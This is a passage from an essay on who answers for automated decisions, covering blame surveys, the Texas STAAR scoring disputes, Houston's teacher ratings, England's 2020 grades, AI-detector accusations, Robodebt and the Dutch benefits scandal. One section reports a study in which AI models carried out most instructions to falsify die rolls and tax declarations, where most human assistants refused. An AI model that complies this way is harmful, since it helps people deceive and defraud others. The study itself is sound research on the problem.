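The bail experiments leave this open, because participants rated one adviser or decision-maker at a time and nobody asked them whether anyone else was responsible, or whether no one was. Low ratings for blame could mean that participants saw the outcome as bad luck. They could also mean that participants held the court or the government responsible, which is one of the explanations that Lima and colleagues offer for the low ratings of liability. (Another is that at least 21 US states pay nothing to people they have wrongly imprisoned, so Americans may not expect compensation from anyone.)

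Surveys can show whom people blame, but people can be badly wrong about who deserves it. If a better survey found that nearly everyone blames the marking tool for the student's 38, Matthias could still say they are wrong, because a machine can't be responsible. Danaher could say the result confirms his fear, since people want to blame someone and have settled on something that can't deserve it. After the Air France crash, newspaper readers who had heard mostly about the pilots would have blamed the pilots.

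Surveys are more useful against arguments that rely on what everybody supposedly feels. Kiener's case for strict answerability depends on us being appalled by a lorry driver who shrugs off a death, and Goetze's case for moral entanglement depends on what we expect of parents whose child has poured gravy on a cousin. If most people didn't react this way, both arguments would lose much of their support. The bail experiments give some indirect support to Kiener and Tigard, who separate answering for a decision from deserving blame for it. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the decision, and their ratings for this didn't fit with those for tasks and duties or with those for cause, blame and liability.

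But they asked the AI to justify itself almost as much as they asked the human. Lima and colleagues conclude that courts need AI systems that can explain their outputs. Participants might have been just as content with an explanation from whoever chose the system, but the survey didn't offer that option. That explanation may matter more to the student, because a list of the features that lowered her mark doesn't explain why the department thought it acceptable to fail people this way.

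Lima and colleagues go further and suggest holding AI systems responsible alongside people, on the grounds that morality is a human construction and the public already seems inclined to do so. They add that this must not obscure the responsibility of designers and users, which would be hard to ensure when a head of department would rather students were angry with the software. Their participants were younger, better educated and far more liberal than Americans in general, and none had anything at stake in the bail decisions they read about.

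### What teachers think students believe

Teachers may act on guesses about whom students will trust, and those guesses can be wrong. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 school students aged 12 to 18 and 15 schoolteachers in Germany. They showed each person eight illustrated stories about classroom AI, in which either the student or the software controlled one of four things: what to study, what data to share, when to get help, or whom to work with. Every story had both a good and a bad ending. The researchers then matched students' themes with teachers' themes on the same topic, which gave 55 pairs to compare.

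Both groups doubted that software could judge what a particular child needs, and wanted a person to be able to overrule it. One 14-year-old worried that the system would mistake a typo for a gap in knowledge and choose the next task accordingly. Another student pointed out that software can't tell when someone is feeling low and wants to work with friends.

The students said they trusted their teachers more than AI because teachers knew them better. Many of the teachers expected the opposite. One thought students would accept a task more readily from a computer than from a teacher who had chosen it deliberately. Another said that when teachers put students into groups, the students suspect them of trying to split up troublemakers, but a computer seems to have no such motive.

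Nagashima and colleagues worry that teachers who hold this mistaken belief will step back and give less of the help that students want from them. There is also a danger the researchers don't discuss. A teacher who thinks pupils will accept "the computer chose your groups" more easily than "I chose your groups" has a reason to credit the computer with the teacher's own decisions. Rubel and colleagues would call this agency laundering if the teacher did it to avoid giving reasons. If the students are right about themselves, crediting the computer wouldn't work very well anyway.

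Students and teachers also differed on control over data. Students were willing to let their teachers see how they were doing, but they wanted to know what the software shared and with whom. Teachers mostly thought that students would accept monitoring if someone explained it, though one suggested that a student might work under less pressure if he didn't know the software would alert the teacher. Keeping the alert from him may be kind, but it would also prevent him from disputing it.

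This is a small study of imagined situations, and the researchers say that most teachers and students in Germany had not used such systems in class. The teachers and students didn't know one another, so the teachers weren't misjudging these particular students. Teenagers may also be polite about teachers when adults interview them, although one said they hardly talked to their current teacher because they didn't like them. Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. The Greek teachers who distrusted AI still corrected its harsh marks less than a colleague's, and students who say they trust their teachers might still accept a machine's mark without question.

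### Rolling dice through a machine

The clearest evidence that delegation changes conduct comes from a die-rolling game rather than a study of teachers. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

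The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report them. Those who delegated instructed the machine in one of three ways, which differed in how openly they had to ask for a lie.

| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
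| A machine following rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule turning every two into a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what that involves. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating morally easier, because people can cheat without seeing themselves as cheats. A second experiment with 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results among the half or so who did were almost the same.

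One objection is that honesty on a dial isn't quite the same as honesty in a report, because someone who moves the dial a little towards profit may have only a vague idea of what the machine will do. But the pattern held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The researchers hadn't predicted the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, which is harder to explain because writing out a false rule is about as explicit as lying. Part of the reason may be that people who use rules decide once, before any die has rolled, whereas people who report for themselves have to lie again each time.

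In another experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that participants asked for more of it from the AI model. In a similar experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people wanted the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings and the human 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. Much of the extra dishonesty therefore seems to come from delegating vaguely, which people can also do with a human.

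Human and AI assistants differed much more than the people instructing them did. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four AI models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Developers have since replaced all four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so current systems may behave differently. The most effective remedy was to add a sentence to the user's instructions expressly forbidding false reports. General reminders about honesty and fairness would be easier to apply to every task, but they worked less well.

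It is unclear whether delegation weakened anyone's sense of responsibility. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral feelings afterwards and couldn't find a clear pattern. People behaved as though the result was less their own doing, but they may have felt fully responsible and cheated because the dial made it easy to hide. The Greek teachers' results offer a little support for a weakened sense of responsibility, since their impression that the AI was responsible accounted statistically for some of the harsh marks they let stand. Feeling less responsible would not have made either group less responsible, because then anyone could escape blame for a lie by choosing the right machine.

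### From dice to marks

These participants saw the die and knew the right number, but the lecturer who signed the student's 38 didn't know that her answer was worth 62. He also gained time rather than money, and he wasn't trying to get a false mark past anyone. The experiment therefore does little to explain why people approve wrong marks from machines.

It may be more relevant to his signature. By signing, he reports that he has checked the mark, and he knows whether he has, though he doesn't know her true mark. An "approve all" button lets him imply that he has checked without stating anything false, much as the dial did. If the form made him tick either "I have read this script" or "I have not read this script" for each student, he would have to lie outright or admit that he hadn't looked. The die game suggests that more lecturers would be honest on a form like this, though no one has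 tried it with real marking.

The closest parallel is a department with a motive to inflate its results, such as one whose funding depends on how many students pass. The head would probably hesitate to write a rule that turns every 38 into a 40, because anyone who read it would see its purpose. She might feel easier about training the marking tool on scripts from a year when marking was unusually generous, or telling it to "support student success". Similarly, few tutors in an admissions office that needs money would write down that wealthy applicants should come first, but one might ask a ranking tool to favour applicants who are likely to accept a place and stay, which could have much the same effect. In both cases the people in charge could say, more or less sincerely, that they never asked for that outcome.

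A game played for about 25 cents can't show how often this happens. Cheating in the die game harms only the researchers who pay, while a rejected applicant is an identifiable person who may appeal. Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in the game predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but that evidence is about people who cheat in person. Universities also make such choices in committees, which can stop a bad idea or make everybody feel less responsible for it. The researchers also note that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a private conversation with a colleague.

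If a head teacher quietly asked a human examiner to find two more marks for every student who scored 38, the examiner might refuse and might tell the exam board. Most of the human assistants in the experiments refused to cheat fully, even when they were paid to comply. An institution that replaces its examiners with a model loses some people who might have objected, and the model may comply unless someone has written a prohibition into its instructions.

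Köbis and colleagues recommend always letting people do a task themselves, or making that the default. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants in the later experiments said they would rather do it themselves next time. A lecturer with 120 scripts would give up thirty-eight hours by opting out, so the option may be of little use to him. They also recommend avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do, which suits universities better. The head could still decide to treat borderline students generously, but she would have to write "add two marks to any script on 38 or 39" and show it to the exam board.

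## Who answered when exam boards and schools used automated decisions

Texas already uses something like the student's marking tool on a much larger scale. In spring 2024, software alone scored about 72 per cent of the 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading exams. Three other cases, from Houston, England and a university in Georgia, involve different decisions. In all four, it matters what the institution delegated, who could check the result, who got the blame, what the people affected could do about it, and who paid.

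### Written answers in Texas

The Texas Education Agency runs the exams, which are called STAAR. It began using the scoring software in December 2023, after redesigning the tests to include many more written questions. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The company Cambium trained the software on answers that people had scored, to predict the score a person would give.

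The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* sets out the procedure. The software scores every answer. People then score about a tenth of the answers, chosen at random, plus those that look unusual and those where the software is least confident. Their score replaces the software's, and they never see the software's score, which protects them from anchoring. After the exams, Cambium retrained the software on part of the random sample and rescored everything. (State officials stress that the program isn't generative AI and doesn't learn from one answer to the next. That is compatible with retraining it between one round of scoring and another.)

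An essay gets a zero without anyone reading it if it has eight words or fewer, or if at least 80 per cent of its text is copied from the passage, the question or the directions. In spring 2024 this happened to about a tenth of essays, counting blank answers and refusals.

The first results included more zeros than before. In NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*, school leaders suspect the software, while the agency attributes the zeros to a stricter rubric and notes that many of the December candidates were retaking the exam. Under the rubric, an essay that gets no marks for ideas also gets none for grammar and spelling, so the agency may be right, but the zeros alone can't show which explanation is correct.

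A district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the test. It pays $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. According to Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, requests on reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After the 2026 reviews, the agency raised more than 13,300 scores, about a fifth of the number of requests. Software had originally given 58 per cent of the raised scores, and people had given the rest.

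### Why the rescores don't give an error rate

It does not follow that a fifth of the scores were wrong or that software made most of the mistakes.

Districts choose which tests to send for rescoring, and they choose the ones they expect to gain from, so the results depend on how well they pick as well as on how well the tests were scored. Dallas sent more than 5,100 tests, and 34 per cent came back higher, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's report. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district says that 144 of its 597 tests changed score, including 29 per cent of those for grades 3 to 8 and 8 per cent of the high-school English exams. Northside sent 60 tests, and three reached a higher performance level.

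The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the agency also doesn't lower scores. The count therefore leaves out errors in a student's favour, and it can include scores that rose only because the second reader was more generous. In the random sample from 2024, two human readers gave an essay different scores for its ideas 31 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the school year. Neither reader was harsher on average, so roughly half of the differences were upwards, and between one essay in six and one in five would have got a higher score for ideas from the second reader than from the first. The final score adds the two readers' scores together, which evens out some of this, but a good part of the 13,300 could be ordinary disagreement between markers.

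The agency's figure, that fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers changed, has the opposite fault because it counts every unrescored answer as correct.

Software had done the original scoring for 58 per cent of the raised scores, and people for 42 per cent. If the work was divided in 2026 as it was in 2024, software scored 72 per cent of all answers and people 28 per cent, so raised scores were nearly twice as common, per answer, where a person had done the original scoring. This doesn't show that people are worse at scoring, since they get the hardest answers, which are often hard because they lie on the border between two scores.

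The random sample allows a fairer comparison, because nobody selected the answers for difficulty. On short answers, two people gave the same score 84.8 per cent of the time on average, and the software matched the human score 87.1 per cent of the time. On one fourth-grade reading question, two people agreed 67.9 per cent of the time and the software matched the human score 72.4 per cent of the time. On a tenth-grade question, two people agreed 84.1 per cent of the time, while the software matched the human score 79.5 per cent of the time.

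The software's essay scoring is harder to judge, because the report gives no human comparison for the final scores. The software's total for ideas, out of six, matched the human total exactly on 49 to 59 per cent of essays and was more than a point away on 7 to 13 per cent. These results call for caution because they come from Cambium's tests of its own software and because, as with GPT-4's marks in economics, agreement with human scorers can't reveal a prejudice the software shares with them.

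### Who gets a human reader in Texas

Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), only a district's testing staff can request a rescore, so parents can't send in a test themselves. Districts have their own interest in the outcome, because the state grades schools from A to F partly on these tests and can replace an elected school board after years of poor results. Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five of its schools. The North East district in San Antonio reviewed its students' scores and sent no tests because it decided that rescoring wouldn't help its scores or ratings. Northside used a statistical model to find promising campuses, and all 60 tests it sent came from one of them, so a child with an equally doubtful score at another Northside school didn't get a second reader.

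Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays by students within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). Like the lecturer's reading of scripts near the pass mark, this can miss badly underscored essays, because the error can leave a student too far below the line to qualify. One district responded by requesting rescores for students who were two points away.

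If the agency charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts paid it roughly $2.6 million. The agency says that scoring essays by hand would cost an extra $15 to 20 million a year, so schools would have paid back between an eighth and a sixth of that saving. This doesn't include the staff time they spent choosing tests. Rachel White, who studies educational leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, told Menchaca that the requests point to a "trust problem", regardless of who did the scoring.

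The agency's own checks have helped more students than the requests did. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes a separate annual review of very short typed answers, in which experts gave extra credit to about 27,200 students. For example, they might accept "ferst" where the key said "first". The essay software didn't score any of these answers, so the review isn't evidence of how well that software works. But the agency found the answers that deserved credit without any school having to suspect a mistake or risk a fee.

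Teachers and individual scorers have attracted little of the blame. Districts instead sued the education commissioner, Mike Morath. Their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) accuses him of introducing computer scoring without making sure that scores stayed valid and reliable. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) reversed a lower court's decision and found for the commissioner. In a related case, according to The Texas Tribune (2024), an appeals court held that state law gives him broad discretion and was meant to keep school ratings "out of the courts". The commissioner is plainly responsible for the system, but the districts couldn't make him answer for it in court.

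### Teacher evaluation in Houston

Houston's teachers did better in court. Their district had used software called EVAAS to estimate each teacher's effect on test scores, the practice that Rubel and colleagues describe as agency laundering. Education Week (2017) reports that the estimates counted for a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Soon after adopting the system, the district announced a goal of firing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News Service. The software's maker, SAS Institute, treated the calculations as a trade secret and showed them to neither the teachers nor the district, so the district couldn't check the numbers it relied on.

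The local teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, and the district asked for judgment without a trial. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), the magistrate judge refused that request on one claim, that the district had denied teachers due process, meaning a fair procedure for contesting the case against them. He rejected their other constitutional claims. He didn't find that the scores were inaccurate or order the district to stop using them, so some accounts overstate the decision when they say that the teachers won in 2017.

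The court's reasoning still put the district in a difficult position. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) calls the secrecy of private companies "understandable" and sets it against the constitutional right to due process. Teachers had said that without the calculations they couldn't tell whether an error had lowered their scores. The district had no calculations to give them, so at a trial it would have had to defend dismissing teachers on grounds that neither side could examine.

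American School & University reports that the district settled that October, before any trial, and agreed to stop using the method. The American Federation of Teachers, the local union's parent body, said it expected the change to last because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard of due process that the court had described. That is the union's reading of a settlement it had negotiated, but it fits the facts.

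One of the nine, Daniel Santos, had won teaching awards but was rated ineffective. Education Week also notes that the method put teachers of high-achieving students and of English learners at risk of lower scores. If so, the errors affected particular groups of teachers, as an unreliable marking tool's errors might affect students who use unorthodox methods.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in public accountability, because the district had handed part of its judgement to a company that wouldn't discuss it. The court asked whether a teacher could contest a wrong score, which it could decide without finding out who had caused the error. The district had a duty to make that possible, whatever SAS chose to disclose. Texas can meet a similar demand more easily, because a person can reread an essay without knowing how the software scored it, whereas nobody in Houston could work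 out a teacher's score independently.

### England's grades in 2020

In 2020, England openly used a statistical model, which was not artificial intelligence in the usual sense, to set students' grades. The government had cancelled the national exams when the pandemic closed schools. Teachers sent the exam boards a proposed grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ministers had instructed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep results in line with earlier years, and the teachers' grades were much too high for that, so Ofqual had the boards apply the model.

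For A-levels, which 18-year-olds take, the model started from the grades each school had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted those grades if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

Suppose a class had 20 students, and the model predicted 10 per cent As, 30 per cent Bs, 40 per cent Cs and 20 per cent Ds. The top two students would get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. If the teacher had proposed five As, the students ranked third, fourth and fifth would drop to a B, however good their work was. A gifted student at a school that had never had an A in the subject was unlikely to get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful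 of students will do. This helped private schools, which have more small classes.

Ofqual's method was a formula, not a learning system. Nobody trained it on students' answers, and anyone with the data could have repeated the calculation. Ofqual published the method on results day, so the designers could not claim that the outcome was unforeseeable in the way Matthias describes.

The results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. Schools could appeal if the boards had used the wrong data, but a student couldn't appeal simply because she deserved a better grade than the model had given her. A late promise to let students rely on their mock exam results failed when Ofqual published rules for it and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, after several days of protest,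 the government and Ofqual agreed to give students whichever was higher, their teacher's grade or the model's.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted new leadership there. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his job for another year. Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, but the model had made that year's grades resemble earlier ones, as its designers intended and his own government had asked.

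The remark fits Rubel and colleagues' conditions for agency laundering quite well, except for one. The government was responsible for the policy, a calculation was among the causes of the grades, and the phrase made it sound as though the calculation had acted by itself. But although ministers had earlier defended the model as robust, by late August nobody could credit it with reliability any more, so the remark was more like scapegoating.

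The reversal didn't produce accurate grades. Nobody had sat the exams, so there was no true result to compare with the model's grades or the teachers'. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and it is hard to believe that students had improved that much in a year. Many teachers must have been generous, and on average the model may have been closer to what the exams would have shown. Students didn't accept that as a reason for their own grades. They could see that the model had used other people's results to decide theirs. Some lost university places to other applicants during the four-day delay, and universities then had to find room for more students than they had planned for.

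### Accusations from AI detectors

In October 2023 Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received a zero for a paper the university believed she had written with AI. According to The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?*, she said she had used only Grammarly, a writing checker the university recommended. The university put her on academic probation, and the misconduct and appeals process lasted six months. The zero stayed in her grade average, and she lost her scholarship.

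The detection software estimated who had written the paper, and people at the university turned that estimate into a penalty. This is the student's account. The case isn't quite a simple false alarm, because Grammarly suggests wording and a university could reasonably ask whether a student had relied on it too heavily. But if a university recommends a tool and then punishes a student for using it, the university is responsible for the unclear rule, not the student or the detector.

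Detectors are common in schools too. In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 43 per cent of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used one in the 2024–25 school year. Members of the European Network for Academic Integrity tested a range of detectors and found that all were less than 80 per cent accurate. They concluded that universities and schools shouldn't use the systems they tested. The tested products are older, and newer ones may do better.

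Even a much better detector would accuse many honest students if teachers ran it on everything. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the essays that students write themselves, an honest student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has a 33 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector reacts to features of a person's style. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old near Washington, says that teachers in two classes wrongly accused her over three assignments in one school year. If she is right, a few students may receive most of the false accusations, and each new accusation will seem to confirm the earlier ones.

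A detector's result is harder to check than the decisions in any of the other cases. An examiner can reread a script and judge what mark it deserves, but rereading an essay won't tell a lecturer who wrote it. Drafts and a record of changes can help if the student kept them, and so can a conversation about the essay, but all of these leave the student to prove their innocence. Lucie Vágnerová, an education consultant who advises accused students, says that many lose sleep or seek counselling, and that the process commonly takes weeks or months even for those who say they did nothing wrong. A lecturer who accepts the detector's figure without checking it has handed the accusation to software, and risks very little if it is false.

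### What the four cases imply for the five views

| | Texas written answers | Houston teacher scores | England's 2020 grades | Stevens's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the institution delegated | Most scoring of written answers | A large part of teachers' evaluation | Turning teachers' rankings into grades | Detecting AI-written work |
| Who could check | Human scorers, for about 28 per cent of answers in 2024 | Only the vendor | Ofqual and the exam boards | Nobody with certainty |
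| Who got the blame | The commissioner and his agency | The district | Ofqual, ministers and "the algorithm" | The student |
| Recourse | A human rescore, if the district asked | A lawsuit, which ended in a settlement | Narrow appeals, then a reversal for everyone | A six-month university process |
| Who paid | Districts, for rescores that changed nothing | Teachers, in ratings and the threat of dismissal | Students who lost places, and universities | The student, with her scholarship |

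None of the four is a clear case of Matthias's gap, because in each, somebody chose the system knowing roughly what it would do. The two that came closest to leaving people without an answer did so because SAS kept its method secret and because nobody can confirm a detector's result by looking at the essay. England's method was neither secret nor based on machine learning, but the government still had to abandon the way it treated students. This supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim that learning machines are only one source of the problem. However, all four cases reached a newspaper or a court, and a gap that left nobody to accuse would probably go unreported, so they can't show that gaps never occur.

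Elish's prediction that blame falls on the nearest human fits the three public cases poorly. Teachers in England supplied the rankings, but hardly anyone held them responsible for the results. Blame went higher, to a commissioner, a district and a regulator. Where blame falls may depend on how many people the decision hurts at once. Houston's teachers had a union, Texas districts have lawyers, and England's students all received their grades on the same morning. Stevens faced her university alone, and the blame fell on her as the nearest human. If that is the pattern, a marking tool that fails one student in fifty, at different times and in different departments, is more likely to leave each of them to dispute the result alone with the lecturer.

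The view that institutions should answer has the most support, though it matters which institution answers and to whom. Houston's district had to answer because the teachers could demand something it couldn't supply. The Texas agency does answer, but students can reach it only through their district, which has an interest in its own rating. Kun describes accountability as a process that should end in changes to the system. By that standard, Texas has made a small change, automatic rescoring, while Houston and England dropped their systems altogether. Nothing in The Independent's account suggests that Stevens's complaint changed how her university uses detectors.

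England's officials left for different reasons and were at fault to different degrees, which bears on Kiener's worry about choosing among too many answerable people. A regulator and a civil servant lost their posts, while the minister who had set the aim kept his. The reversal helped the students and would have helped them just as much if no one had left.

Evidence from Texas gives some support to accepting less explanation in return for fewer errors. The software there agreed with human scorers on short answers about as often as they agreed with one another. England is a harder case, because a method that may have been more accurate on average was dropped after four days. Those who favour this exchange could reply that the model, unlike a marking tool, never read any student's work, and that students would have put up with errors from a method that did. That is reasonable, but it partly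 supports the defenders of professional judgement. People seem to want a decision about their work to depend on their work, and they will reject a method that is more accurate on average if it does not.

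## Who answered in welfare, courts, hiring and customer service

England's government dropped its grading model four days after students saw their results. Australia's government took more than four years to drop Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, although its flaw was about as easy to explain. Someone given a wrong debt cannot tell whether nobody will have to answer for the decision or somebody will in eight years. Five cases from outside education help to distinguish the two situations.

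### A year's income spread evenly

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings people had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered a longer period, often a whole year. The department therefore divided the total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

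In an invented example, a woman works from July to December, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. In January she stops work to study and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. She earns nothing while she studies, so she is entitled to the full $500. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
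|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $0 | $100 |

Averaging makes it look as though the department overpaid her by $400 a fortnight, so she gets a bill for $5,200 that she doesn't owe. Someone with steady wages would have got the right result. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

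The department had used averaging before, but only as a last resort. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by Glenn (2017), the acting ombudsman at the time, describes the older procedure, in which an officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. This was slow, so each year the department investigated only about 20,000 of roughly 300,000 discrepancies. Under the new system, a computer sent the letters, the department stopped using those powers, and the person had to find the payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. The system filled any gap in the evidence with the averaged figure. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews this way in 2016–17.

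That reversed the burden of proof. A debt stood unless the person disproved it, with evidence that the department itself could have demanded. The department also had reason to expect that many people wouldn't try, because only 40 per cent of people in a 2015 pilot contacted it after the first letter.

Glenn asked for clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made its decisions. The department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown its mistakes, so Robodebt was very unlikely to fail that test, and it continued for another two and a half years.

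### Who answered for Robodebt

The Commonwealth of Australia has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Commonwealth claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, despite legal advice and many tribunal decisions against the method.

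The Australian government returned the money before the public got an explanation. In 2020 it cancelled the debts, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. In 2021 it settled a class action for about $112 million. A new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, in August 2022, and the commission reported in July 2023.

The commission traced the scheme to early 2015, when Morrison was minister for social services. In February he signed a document reporting his department's advice that the proposal would need a change in the law. By 3 March the version prepared for Cabinet said that no change was needed, and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry" about what had happened to the legal problem. It also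 found that Alan Tudge, the minister who ran the department from 2016, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In the preface to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal foundation.

A sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate, arguing that the Royal Commission had already covered the ground. More than 1,200 people complained. Sorensen's *Mistake or misconduct?* recounts that the NACC's inspector then found its head had committed misconduct by taking part in the decision after declaring a close association with one of the six. Someone else had to reconsider whether to investigate.

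The investigation that followed ended in March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the social services department while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman, the first outside body to examine Robodebt. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody to prosecutors because the key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

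The two inquiries explain Morrison's ignorance differently. The Royal Commission blamed him for not asking, much as Holly Smith would blame the man who threw away the gym's booklet unread. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison says the NACC's finding clears him of misleading Cabinet. It clears him of corruption, but a minister can be at fault for not asking a question without being corrupt.

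A separate inquiry into public servants' conduct could impose reprimands, fines and demotions. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that by June 2024 the inquiry had found seven current or former officials in breach of their duties, with seven cases still open. The final number found in breach was twelve.

Compensation grew after the Royal Commission released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the claimants would have had to show that particular officials knew or recklessly ignored that the scheme was unlawful and that it would harm people. Beach, the judge who approved the new settlement in June 2026, thought that hard to prove. But if the claimants had proved it, he wrote, making the Commonwealth liable for its officials would have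 been "smooth sailing".

The Commonwealth will pay up to $475 million more in compensation, shared among about 125,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to someone's death. Services Australia expects the fixed payments by March 2027 and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government had expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost at more than $2.4 billion.

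Some victims wanted more than money. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the government emptied of $11,500 without warning in 2017, was not surprised that nobody would face charges. Danaher's retribution gap describes her position fairly well, except that two people had been found at fault and the obstacle to charges was the law of evidence.

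### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, but the Dutch tax authority used a system closer to those that worry Matthias. From 2013, a self-learning model scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that nobody told them why an application had scored highly. They could look for a problem but couldn't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

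A harsh rule did at least as much damage as the model. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The model helped to decide which parents came under suspicion, but people had chosen the rule that could ruin those parents financially. The authority also pursued groups of families without using the model. In 2014 it stopped paying benefits to a few hundred families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the national ombudsman criticised it for this in 2017.

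Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised many more. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

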